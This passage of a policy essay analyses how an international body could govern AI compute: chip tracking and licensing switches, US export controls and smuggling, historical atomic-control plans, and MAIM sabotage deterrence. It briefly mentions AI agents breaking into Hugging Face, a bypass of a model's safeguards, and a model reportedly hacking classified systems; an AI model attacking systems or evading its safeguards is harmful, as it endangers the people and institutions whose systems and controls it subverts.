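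Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find small sites, inspectors would need sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, but a government that might be hiding the chips would control much of this evidence. At the table's speed, 5,000 chips split evenly among fifty hidden sites could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days if they worked as one cluster, though slow connections between sites would make the run take much longer.

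For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would announce transfers 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could write it off and repair it in secret.

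Members could normally buy chips, but they would need approval from both the United States and China to buy chipmaking machines, because a member might build a chip industry and then leave the agreement. The two governments could also cap the world's yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and repeat samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so slow connections can prevent training while still letting the chips answer questions. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its operators would have to switch it off.

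These checks work better against training than against harmful use of existing models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models OpenAI had already trained. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think running existing models would speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but they warned that monitoring would become harder the longer AI advanced before an agreement began.

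### Chips that need a licence to work

A government can expel inspectors, so some researchers want the chips themselves to depend on outside permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes how this could work:

1. A regulator sends the owner a small file, the licence, which allows one particular chip a set amount of work.
2. The chip checks the regulator's digital signature and confirms that it has not used the same licence before.
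3. The chip counts its work against the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts until it receives a new licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows a chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use that up in just under six days, so a regulator could stop a cluster within a week by refusing to renew its licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likens this to a pause button for chips already installed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which the chip slows down instead of stopping when its licence expires. That could keep essential services running during a dispute, but it would also leave the defector some computing power.

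Owners might save up licences for a confrontation. A defector with ten unused six-day licences for every chip could carry on for about two months. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring proof that a chip had used its last licence before issuing another. An owner might also tamper with the chip or steal the key that regulators use to sign licences. Petrie suggests that each licence could require signatures from several regulators, which would make theft harder and prevent any one regulator from controlling the switch alone.

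Petrie's design only turns chips on or off and cannot distinguish forbidden training from medical research. Since each licence covers a single chip, the regulator could stop one data centre without shutting down the country's others. But if the defector moved its project into a data centre that also served hospitals and banks, refusing the licences would harm them too.

The technology is not ready for use against a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the highly feasible mechanisms provide monitoring or administrative enforcement, while off-switches and licensing built into hardware still need research and development. Petrie thought an update to firmware, the basic software inside a chip, could bring a simpler version to existing chips sooner. But owners could refuse the update, as Scher and colleagues point out, or defeat it by physical tampering.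 Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable state trying to cheat secretly. A state that had decided to defect openly would not need to hide its tampering, so it would be even harder to stop.

Even after engineers had a secure design for remote deactivation, manufacturers would have to build it into new chips, and members would have to refit or retire the old ones. The MIRI draft therefore relies on inspectors at first and leaves remote deactivation for later.

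### Denial by default and denial by attack

If chips need regular licences, a defector's project would stop even if the authority were paralysed, because the authority would fail to renew the licences. If the authority relied on attack instead, the project would continue until someone ordered a strike.

This removes one weakness in the earlier example, where a state raced because it saw a 15 per cent risk that the authority would be removed or paralysed. With licences, it matters more that the chips stop as designed and that the defector doesn't have enough unlicensed chips elsewhere. If each of these conditions has a probability of 0.9, the project fails with a probability of 0.81, just above the 0.80 needed for deterrence. If smuggling lowers the second probability to 0.8, the probability of failure falls to 0.72 and the state races.

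Denial by default can also harm members that keep the rules. If a dispute stopped the authority from acting, everyone's licences would expire, and businesses and public services would lose computing power along with the defector. Members would probably demand automatic renewal whenever the authority failed to respond. But a defector could then wait for a dispute and get its licences renewed.

The two versions of the MIRI draft differ on whether a training run can proceed without explicit approval. In the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a run in the monitored range counts as approved if the agency does not reply within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. In the later version, American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing.

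An attack is still necessary against chips that the authority cannot switch off. It can end a project quickly, but it may start a war if the target is a nuclear power, and its effects may not last. Scher and colleagues give attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. The Stuxnet cyberweapon destroyed centrifuges there in 2010, yet Israel and the United States still thought they needed to bomb nuclear sites in 2025.

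Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give the authority far more time to react. Scher and colleagues think a defector might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They prefer to supervise the chips, because destroying them would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI, but they accept that a defector could break out much sooner under supervision.

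### American export controls since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making them. The first rule covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower connections for China, including the H800 that DeepSeek used for V3, and the United States restricted those a year later. It added high-bandwidth memory to the restrictions in December 2024. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China.

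The controls were meant to keep China behind, not to end its AI development, so Chinese progress alone does not show that they failed. They also illustrate how hard it is to keep an export limit effective when companies can sell chips that fall just below it.

The US government also kept changing its policy. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, and a few months later it allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it decided to allow the much stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on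 Nvidia*.

These reversals probably made the controls a less credible threat. A state that expects to buy its way out of a ban, or to wait for the policy to change, will think it is less likely to be stopped. Commercial pressure added to the uncertainty. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful campaign to remove a measure from the annual defence bill that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. The reversals also gave Beijing a reason to develop its own chips, since it could not rely on American supply even when Washington allowed sales.

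### How much went through anyway

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that anyone was smuggling the company's restricted chips into China, but he conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that it was happening (WKYU, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Huang also wrote in his testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

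One investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Nvidia put it on a no-sell list in June 2025, after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

The total amount of chip smuggling is uncertain, but individual cases are large. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, and had earlier indicted three others over a route through Thailand and Malaysia. A senator's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

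Eight networks at $100 million each would total $800 million, enough to buy roughly 25,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, or fewer if smugglers charged a premium. A single cluster of that size could reach the MIRI limit in about 11 hours at the speed given in the table. Most of the smuggled chips may be scattered among many buyers, but smuggling could defeat a worldwide ban even at a scale that hardly matters for a policy of staying ahead.

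### Where the law stands in late 2026

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. Congress had not yet passed it.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries.
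- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict more chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the rules to foreign companies. ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines.

One way to track a chip is to send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

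In March the industry's trade association called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do it. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can report the chips' location for American audits. The software may reveal that a chip has been diverted, but it does not stop the chip from working.

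In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. It also lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable method, so a smuggler who knew the schedule could move borrowed chips into place before the auditors came. For the same reason, an international authority's inspectors would need to arrive at short notice.

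### Which failures an authority would share

An authority would still have to deal with smuggling through resellers, and it would have to count the chips that had already disappeared. Companies that lose sales would put pressure on it, and engineers would learn to work around its technical limits. The MIRI draft counts a cluster's combined capacity, so selling many weaker chips instead of a few strong ones would not evade its limit, but better algorithms still would.

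Some failures of the American chip controls come from the United States acting alone. Malaysia and Thailand have no treaty duty to enforce American rules, whereas members of an authority would have to register chips and report transfers. China never accepted the controls and sees them as a rival's way of staying ahead. It would have less reason to help smugglers under an agreement that also opened American data centres to inspection, provided it did not want to race. The MIRI draft would require both the United States and China to agree to any relaxation, so an American president could no longer unilaterally reopen sales in return for a share of the revenue.

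The same requirement could make enforcement harder. Under the draft's general voting rule, the Executive Council needs consensus for any new action, including a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. So although either government could stop the other's training run by withholding a signature, it could also block an inspection of its own hidden data centre.

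## Whether control of chips leaves states able to leave

An authority that stops a race by withholding chips does not have to govern anyone's territory, so it would have strong power over AI projects but little over almost anything else. Its members keep their armies, police and taxes, so if its officials began to abuse their position, governments could still send soldiers to close its offices. This is a hopeful answer to critics who argue that an authority able to enforce its rules could also keep itself in power.

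Andrea Miotti, one of the three people who proposed MAGIC, argues for this kind of enforcement in Persuasion. He thinks a group of countries could ban superintelligence and deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, because so few companies make the necessary chips. His plan does not call for an international army.

Suppliers that refuse chips to a defector can also refuse them to a state that has resigned with proper notice. That state would be legally free to train a frontier model but would lack the chips to do it. So the better chip denial works against defectors, the less a state gains by leaving lawfully. The MIRI draft also provides for taking a departing state's clusters, but even under a treaty that let the state keep them, its chips would age and nobody would replace them.

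### What an army could recover

Soldiers who occupied the authority's headquarters could end its inspections, fines and favouritism the same day, but they could not restore a supply of chips. Even a captured factory would soon stop without Dutch technicians and imported materials. A rebellion would therefore give reformers most of what they wanted but do little for a state that wanted to race. If the authority relied on its own missiles instead of control of chips, defeating it would free both the reformers and the states that wanted to race.

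This advantage shrinks as economies come to depend on AI. A government whose banks and hospitals need new chips every few years may put up with a lot of abuse to keep getting them. Its army will probably need chips too, so after a decade without them, a state might be unable to win a war even if it still had its soldiers.

One remedy would be to guarantee every state, member or not, chips that can run existing AI systems but cannot train new ones. A state seeking reform could then leave without wrecking its economy. Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the technologies whose development has to start early. The guarantee would not suit an authority that feared misuse of existing models, and somebody would still have to honour it.

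### Who holds the switch

Political scientists have studied this kind of power in banking and the internet. Farrell and Newman (2019) call it weaponized interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as exploiting one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Businesses build networks around a few hubs because hubs are efficient, and governments with authority over the hubs can then use them for coercion.

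Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a government can use a hub. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, and it can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either one requires both legal authority over the hub and suitable domestic institutions. The United States, for example, could collect data from its internet companies but had no institutions for ordering them to exclude another country.

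An AI treaty could likewise let the authority track where chips go but give someone else the power to cut off access to them. Which states can leave the treaty then depends on who holds that power.

The authority would own no factories, so it would probably control chips through the licences they need to keep working. A departing state's chips would then stop within days. If the keys for signing licences disappeared when the authority was dissolved, the chips of the states that had dissolved it would stop too. Members could keep copies of the keys, but a member with a complete copy could license its own chips and race.

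**If a single state controlled the chip supply**, it could deny chips to every other state. It could leave the authority and keep its own supply, while other members could in effect leave only with its permission. If it was also the state most likely to defect, the power to cut off chips would not protect anyone from the main danger.

When several states control the supply of chips, it matters whether their products are substitutes. Suppose three governments each control a stage of production that nobody can replace. If each would refuse a defector with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is above 0.99. But a wronged state that has left needs all three to resume supply, and if each would agree with a probability of 0.8, the chance that all do is only about 0.51. If there are instead two interchangeable suppliers with the same probabilities,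 both must refuse to cut off the defector, which has a probability of 0.64, while the wronged state needs only one to agree, which has a probability of 0.96.

However, governments that share a chokepoint may not be independent of one another, and joint control can then amount to control by whichever government can threaten the rest. Farrell and Newman expected that as long as the United States and its allies agreed, they could cut others off from SWIFT, the Belgian-based service banks use to send each other payment messages. But in November 2018, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after American pressure, although European governments opposed the renewed sanctions on Iran.

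### Eighteen days without two models

The US government used such a switch in June 2026, on AI models rather than chips, when it issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived on 12 June and barred even the company's own foreign employees from the two models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, as Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

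The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

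Anthropic believed officials issued the order in reaction to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and it should not be read as an attempt to coerce allies. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls the order a kneejerk response and argues that Washington could pressure its allies in less self-destructive ways than shutting off its most profitable companies. The order was also clumsy, since it was aimed at foreigners but took the models away from Americans too.

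Even so, foreign users lost both models overnight without breaking any rule, and their governments had no say in when access would return. Chips that a state owned would have kept working after such an order. A state that rents its AI from abroad has therefore given up much of its ability to leave, even if it has a large army.

European governments drew this conclusion quickly. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reports that European leaders called for Europe to develop its own frontier models. Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about whether it could. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and operate its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and preferred that it secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed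 by credible trade threats.

Röttger's proposal depends on Europe having something to withhold in return, which it has in lithography. When the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain alliance, in late June, it obtained an informal assurance that it would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's machines. Its chief digital official, Roberto Viola, also asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but Reiners reports that he did not get it. Europe thus kept control of its own exports but won no limit on America's power to cut off supplies. Each side can hurt the other, which may make both more careful, but a country that controls no chokepoint lacks this protection.

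### How long a cut-off would last

China has been working to escape these chokepoints for years. Farrell and Newman trace a major change in its policy to 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and Beijing reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. By 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making fairly advanced phone processors for Huawei with older lithography machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

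Moving from a prototype to factory production takes a long time, and ASML needed many years to do it. The report still suggests that the chokepoint most people consider the hardest to replace may last years rather than decades. A state without China's engineers and money would remain dependent for much longer.

As algorithms improve, every state needs less computing power to reach a given capability. By the estimate in the previous section, the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. Counting improvements that developers make to models after training, the yearly fall may be closer to nine-tenths. The table shows how many years a state under a complete cut-off would have to wait before its chips were enough for a project it cannot carry out today.

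| Share of the necessary computing power it has now | Needs fall by two-thirds a year | The same, and its own chip stock doubles yearly | Needs fall by nine-tenths a year | The same, and its own chip stock doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

A cut-off that leaves a state with a hundredth of the computing power it needs therefore delays it by one and a half to four years. These figures assume that researchers keep improving algorithms and that the state learns of the improvements. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this.

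A state can also skip training by using open-weight models, which developers publish in trained form, so anyone with enough chips can run them and nobody can recall them. Reiners considers Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run. That may overstate their performance, but the gap is short. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A state leaving an authority today could download most of what it had lost. If the treaty had stopped developers everywhere from publishing new models, the state would find only those published before the ban.

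Today's large data centres are also a poor guide to what a defector would build. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to concentrate big training runs in a few places while the runs are legal, but they expect violators of a ban to spread the work over many small sites.

### Why erosion cuts both ways

As chokepoints weaken, a state that leaves the authority has a better chance of developing advanced AI on its own. Better algorithms and Chinese lithography machines will help states that leave to escape corrupt officials, but they will also help states that leave to race. A government that wants to race could sign the treaty, wait until it can make its own chips, and then give notice of withdrawal. Miotti warns in Persuasion that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor.

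Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. Farrell and Newman argue that the more often privileged states exploit their position, the more others will try to escape it. They agree with Drezner that the greatest risk to American network power is that allies will defect, because they control hubs of their own or could build alternatives. Europe's response to losing access to two models for 18 days fits this prediction, though so far it consists mostly of plans. To keep its chokepoint, an authority would have to cut states off rarely, for reasons known in advance, and guarantee supply to those that complied. Reiners recommends that the United States offer a similar guarantee.

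As chip controls became less effective, an authority would have to watch more people or threaten more force. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds a year, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years to stay equally strict. After three years, a single H100 would be over the limit. Inspectors who began with a few hundred large data centres would by then need access to universities, small companies and some private homes.

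Records of that kind would show who was researching what, and officials could use them against critics as well as defectors. The authority would have lost much of its power to cut off access to chips (the chokepoint effect) and gained far more power to monitor people (the panopticon effect). The alternative is to attack suspected sites, which requires less information about ordinary people but more weapons. The authority would then lose its main attraction, which was that it did not need an army.

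### Withholding compute and using it

The authority described so far only refuses chips to others. It might also collect chips, for instance by taking custody of clusters that departing states surrender, and run advanced AI on them itself. These two kinds of authority would differ in most of the ways that affect removal.

| | A body that only withholds chips | A body that also runs advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
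| Dependence on members | It needs their money, inspectors and cooperation | AI can earn its income and do much of its staff's work |
| What a state loses by leaving | New chips | New chips and the authority's AI services |
| Against a secret defector | It may fall behind | It has a better chance of staying ahead |
| Against members who rebel | It can cut off supply | It can also break into their computers and design weapons |

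The situation in the last row could arise before superintelligence. Miotti's essay in Persuasion quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. This is one official's remark, quoted without the test conditions in an essay that argues for a ban. If it is roughly right, an authority that ran such a model could read its members' plans to remove it and perhaps disable the forces they meant to use. The chips it had gathered would then raise *A* in the condition *D* < *A* < *R*, even if it recruited no soldiers.

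The authority's promise not to use the chips would be hard to rely on if it held them in its own data centres, because it could break that promise in the time it takes to load a model. If the chips stayed in national data centres and the authority controlled only their licences, it would have to seize them before it could use them. If it destroyed the chips that states surrendered, neither it nor a reformed successor could use them.

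Members could instead inspect the authority with the methods it used on them. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, inspectors check a data centre's records, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. An authority with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If members could account for 99 per cent of them, the remainder would still allow about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the drafters' optimistic speed, well over the MIRI limit for training. To rule out a run above that limit, members would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent.

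States would also have to resist a reasonable request from the authority to have advanced AI of its own. Once chip controls alone no longer stopped defectors, its officials could point out that only a body with such AI could still find a hidden project in time. A government afraid of a rival's secret programme might well agree, and so help create an authority it could no longer remove.

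## Designs that leave the means of enforcement with states

Governments could keep a global AI authority removable by never letting it acquire the means to protect itself. Several designs therefore leave states with enough power to stop both a defector and the authority itself. The designs differ in whom they deter, who can remove the authority, and what position everyone is in afterwards.

### Atomic plants in many countries

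In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to plan the control of atomic energy. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the committee's main technical adviser and wrote most of its report.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected a ban on atomic weapons backed only by inspectors, because the committee saw no promise of adequate security in such a system. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out every dangerous activity itself, from mining uranium to running the plants that made bomb material. States would keep most research and the safer kinds of power reactor, under licence.

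Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the authority would have held all the world's means of making bombs, and a government might have tried to seize some of them. The authority's charter would therefore spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no lead. Other governments, warned by the seizure, could take over the plants in their own territory. The plan did not rely on the authority to defend its plants, because a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the country around it.

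The committee estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. To keep this period long, the authority would hold only small stocks and treat them so that nobody could quickly turn them into bombs. If other governments took a month to respond, the government that made the seizure would have a one-month lead in a project lasting at least a year.

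This plan would deter a government that wanted to be the only one with atomic bombs, but it would do less to deter one that was content for its rivals to have them too. Any host could use ordinary soldiers to end the authority's control over its territory, and the committee planned for the possibility that the authority would collapse completely. After a collapse, every host would be about a year away from having bombs, and countries without plants would be at the hosts' mercy.

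The plan avoids the first premise of the critics' argument, that an authority must be able to overcome the strongest defector. The Atomic Development Authority could not have overcome any state. A defector would have had to fear the other states, which would have kept their armies and had plants within reach.

But the balance would have taken years to establish, and in 1946 the United States had all the bombs and the plants that made them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, their country would still be in a favourable position. The Soviet Union could read this as a reason to refuse the plan.

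### Baruch's punishment without a veto

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a presidential adviser, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch added sanctions for violations and a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would start destroying its bombs only after the plan was in operation.

The council then had 11 members and needed seven votes to make a decision. Without the veto, seven governments could have ordered sanctions against the Soviet Union, and the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would probably have been one of them. The threat would therefore have been much more credible against the Soviet Union than against the United States, which would also still have had its bombs if the plan had collapsed early.

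The Soviet government immediately rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Summerscales reports that it also disliked the idea of Western inspectors on its territory and thought the Americans had an unfair advantage in the Security Council. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the plan's order, so that states would destroy all atomic weapons before setting up controls. The Americans feared that other countries would then build bombs in secret. The talks had failed by 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had been secretly developing throughout.

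Oppenheimer called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The original plan might not have succeeded either. The Soviet government showed cautious interest in it, but would still have had to open its mines to foreigners and trust the United States to give up its lead on schedule. Summerscales describes the original plan as relying on trust. It did rely on trust in having no penalties, but its choice of locations for the plants assumed that trust might fail. The failure of the negotiations shows only that the transition was hard to agree on. Nobody built the plants, so it remains unknown whether the balance would have worked.

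### Whether data centres could be balanced the same way

An AI authority could likewise spread its data centres among countries. By Miailhe's rough estimate, the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. If all new chips went to other countries, the American share would fall to one third once the world's total capacity reached 2.25 times its current level, and the United States would not have to give up any capacity it already has. If the total doubled every year, this would take about 14 months, much less time than building atomic plants on several continents. But the American government would have to let every new chip go abroad during those months.

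The balance would also protect states less than it would have in 1946, for several reasons:

- A seized atomic plant needed a year or more to produce an arsenal, whereas a seized data centre can start a forbidden training run the same day.
- A lead of one month matters little if everyone's progress is slow and steady. It could be decisive if AI systems took over AI research.
- States with equal numbers of chips may have very unequal algorithms and engineers. The 1946 committee expected atomic knowledge to become general, but AI companies keep many of their methods secret.
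- Several states with atomic bombs can deter each other from using them. Several states building superintelligence would each risk losing control of it, and equal shares of chips would not reduce that danger.

A balance of data centres would therefore protect a government better against a rival's dominance than against a disaster the rival caused by accident.

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast, takes almost the opposite approach. It describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the plan has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and every country can check what the others are doing. About 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in data centres large enough for governments to declare, and the checking equipment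 would add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

The scenario places Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, each side would use force or a pre-installed switch to destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that this is meant to stop a defector from seizing a decisive advantage. Whereas the collapse of the 1946 plan would have left every host with a bomb plant, the collapse of this deal would leave both sides with roughly the chips they had at the start, which would suit whichever side was ahead then.

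Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests, and that making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily stabilise relations. A July 2026 critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the country whose economy depended less on AI chips might gain by destroying everyone's. It also finds no agreed way to settle disputes before they reach that stage. Unlike incoming missiles, which radar can detect, a dangerous AI project could be identified only through disputed expert judgment.

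One of the scenario's creators replied that open research and mutual vulnerability would still be much better than the present situation, even if governments settled each dispute as it arose. This is plausible if the alternative is an unrestrained race. But a government deciding whether to sign would also have to consider that its main rival could wreck much of its economy within hours, a danger it does not face today.

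### Deterrence with no authority at all

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states may not need a treaty to deter each other if they can already damage each other's AI projects. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage its project before it succeeds.

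The rivals would first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres and power plants. States would announce these steps in advance, so that each knew what it risked by continuing such a project. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human involvement.

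Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most AI companies have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They want states to leave these weaknesses in place and later add inspections. They see MAIM as a way to gain some years until governments can establish a more stable and verifiable arrangement.

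MAIM avoids the danger of a tyrannical global authority because it creates no global authority. It is much less certain whether MAIM can deter a state that is determined to race.

#### Whether sabotage costs the racer enough

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that a state loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it. If so, the state has little more to lose by racing, and *L*, the loss if someone stops the project, would be close to zero in the earlier deterrence condition, *q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a prize (*G*) of 100 and a loss of 5, the chance of being stopped (*q*) would have to exceed 95 per cent to deter the state.

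Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. The state must spend money protecting its data centres, which slows its research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. They also doubt that any state would continue through every stage of escalation. The first argument describes a way to delay a defector rather than deter one. The second depends on whether rivals are willing to escalate far enough to make *L* large.

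#### Whether rivals would know in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's advocates admit. David Abecassis of MIRI adds that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM did not create this problem, but a state can't sabotage a project it can't see, so poor visibility weakens MAIM more than it would weaken an arrangement that kept chips locked up.

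#### Whether rivals would dare

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. They accept that a government might take the risk if it could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but little time might remain by then.

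*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites earlier cases of sabotage, including the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These two cases show that sabotage can delay a weapons programme, but neither involved one nuclear power attacking another's most valuable project.

Nuclear deterrence offers only limited reassurance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations with a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike starts to pay when the prize reaches

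(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* the damage if that fails and *I* a fixed cost. If π is 0.5 and *I* is 10, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the necessary prize from 120 to 1,020. The fear of disaster therefore holds both sides back. In the paper's model of an AI race, *D* has no effect on the decision, because a state that waits does not make disaster less likely while its rival carries on.

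Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful, since MAIM works by prevention and does not need retaliation. This answers part of the objection, though the answer depends on how reliably sabotage works. If a state can reliably stop its rival's project, waiting does make disaster less likely, and fear of disaster can influence both sides again.

#### Whether the threat would last

Two of the three researchers who doubt that states would strike had already argued, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that covert sabotage may become infeasible as AI improves surveillance. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only option left, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly concludes that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.

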